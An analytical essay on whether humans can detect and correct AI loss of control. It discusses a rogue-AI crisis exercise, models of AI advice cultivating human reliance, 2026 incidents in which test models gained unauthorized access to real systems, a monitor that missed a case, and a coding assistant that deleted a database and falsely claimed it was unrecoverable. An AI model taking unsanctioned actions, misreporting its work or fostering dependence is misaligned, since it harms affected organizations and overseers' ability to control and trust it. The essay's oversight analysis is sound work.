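In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same imaginary crisis four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

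The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could have left them without the option they turned out to need. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

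Many participants doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. It would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate them, some of them abroad, and the participants didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They said the United States had not done the thinking it needed to do for a response plan.

Some participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. But the designers of the exercise had decided how far the agents spread, so this isn't evidence that a real rogue AI would be unstoppable. The government's lack of a plan is better evidence because it concerns the actual government, but it shows that the government is unprepared, which it can still change. The European officials similarly lost time debating whether they faced a crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds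 in advance.

Discussing a shutdown can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but to measure how long one takes, a company would have to rehearse it, with its customers switching to their backups. It would also have to publish the times and the failures.

### Little influence now, or none ever again

A town council might let an AI system make all its planning decisions but keep its planners and the right to cancel the contract at 90 days' notice. A neighbouring council might make its own decisions today but be due to hand them over next month under a contract it cannot cancel. The second council has more control today but is about to lose it permanently, while the first could easily take its decisions back.

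In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for how much meaningful influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A low value of either does not show that people have already lost their influence for good. Showing that requires an explanation of why no realistic means of restoring it remains. A failure to recover by a certain date isn't enough, since people may recover later.

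The paper also suggests checking whether people still have the right to take decisions back, an alternative to the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. If they have all three, they depend on AI but have not permanently lost their influence.

Ending that dependence might still be slow and expensive. Suppose many companies have built their products on an AI model that turns out to be a security risk, and replacing it would take three years. As long as other models are available and nothing prevents the companies from switching, they can still end their dependence. But if a hidden flaw in the model would cause serious damage in six months, they would also need a faster remedy, such as disconnecting it from their most sensitive systems.

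### A measure of individual disempowerment

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a way to measure how much power one person loses to an AI that can only give advice. The example is a driver who asks an AI for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later the driver can't work out the route alone. The index of disempowerment is

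loss = what the person could have attained without the AI − what the person now attains

with both terms valued by the person's original goals. Like influence, this is a difference between two courses of events, only one of which happens.

The index can miss dependence. If the advice is good, the driver may do better than before, so the loss is zero or negative even if the driver can no longer manage alone. Oberman defines human power as the best result that people can guarantee themselves whatever the AI advises, using a fallback plan that doesn't depend on the advice. This definition is more useful for detecting a point of no return. Under Oberman's assumptions, the guarantee can only stay the same or shrink as people follow the advice more often.

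The share of behaviour that follows the advice changes from one exchange to the next:

next reliance = (1 − fading rate) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Cultivation is how strongly the AI's messages encourage reliance. Suppose cultivation is 0.10, the fading rate is 0.05 and reliance starts at zero. After 20 exchanges, reliance is 64%. If the AI then stops cultivating it, reliance halves in about 14 exchanges. With a fading rate of zero, reliance would never fall. So two people could both follow the AI's advice 64% of the time today, but only one would recover. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to stop the cultivation and see whether their reliance fades.

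The model also shows how a safeguard might work. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI that seeks approval has no incentive to encourage reliance in sessions of 15 exchanges, but it does in sessions of 16. Resetting its memory often enough would remove the incentive, though it wouldn't undo harm its advice had already caused.

All of this is theory, with no data on people. The model also compares everyone with their unassisted selves at the start, although Oberman acknowledges that unused skills fade. The model covers one person and one adviser, so it can't show whether a society could still change course.

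### Detection and correction in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during tests. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a similar problem in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 test runs. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

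People acted quickly once they found the problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs in its review. Out-Law News reported that AISI ended its tests and quarantined the affected environments.

Anthropic took much longer to find the problem. The activity at AISI lasted from 25 to 28 July, but Anthropic's first three cases went back as far as April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August and reported in September. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

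These cases show that people can stop today's models under at least some conditions, but the conditions made stopping them easy. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single copy of a model that didn't try to hide what it had done, and no customers depended on the tests.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an off switch requires people to identify the danger in time, reach the components involved, and stop them without creating a greater hazard. In Anthropic's cases, people could safely end the tests at any time, but for months they didn't know that they needed to. On a larger scale, all three conditions could fail if, for example, thousands of copies of an AI were running on different companies' machines in several countries and hospitals relied on some of them.

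The incidents don't show that people are about to lose control for good, either. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that future failures will have far greater consequences as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the danger also depends on how fast defences improve. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the model was in a simulation.

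### The history nobody sees

Even good evidence about actors and tools can't settle whether anyone had influence, because that requires comparing outcomes under different actions, and only one outcome can be observed. If a government acts and no disaster follows, the disaster might not have happened anyway, and if a disaster does follow, a different action might have prevented it.

Forecasts can't easily supply the missing evidence. Suppose experts put the chance of a good outcome at 30% if a government acts and 25% if it doesn't, and each figure is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference is typically wrong by about 14 points, nearly three times the estimated influence of 5 points. An error that affects both figures equally, such as too much optimism about the technology, cancels out, but asking only for the two totals is still a poor way to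 measure a small influence.

An option's chance of success is better estimated by breaking the option into steps. Suppose a disaster is certain unless the government shuts down a system. The government has an 80% chance of noticing the problem in time. If it does, it has a 50% chance of agreeing to act. If it agrees, the shutdown has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 50% chance that no rival restarts the same activity. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of success. Exercises and drills can test most of the steps, and the government can see which one most needs work. The estimate is still a judgement, and it covers only options that someone has thought of.

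Experts can err in either direction. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned and had signed an agreement for the outside evaluator METR to investigate. Developers have a reason to conclude that control is intact, and campaigners for restrictions have a reason to conclude that it is slipping. The European officials could not assess the model's risks independently and had to rely on its developer's account, which made it hard to correct for bias.

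A mistaken report that it is too late can also do harm. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database and falsely told its users that they couldn't restore it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say this delayed the recovery. The users could still restore the database, and the delay was the only harm the false report did.

Declaring a plan hopeless can do permanent damage when the plan depends on several groups. Suppose five governments must act together to stop a dangerous project, and two withdraw because a respected expert says it can't be stopped. The plan then fails, and the expert appears to have been right. Nobody knows how often this happens. Experts can reduce the danger by naming the option that has expired and any that remain. For example, saying "Voluntary limits can no longer prevent this, but a joint shutdown by March still could" gives the five governments a reason to keep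 talking.
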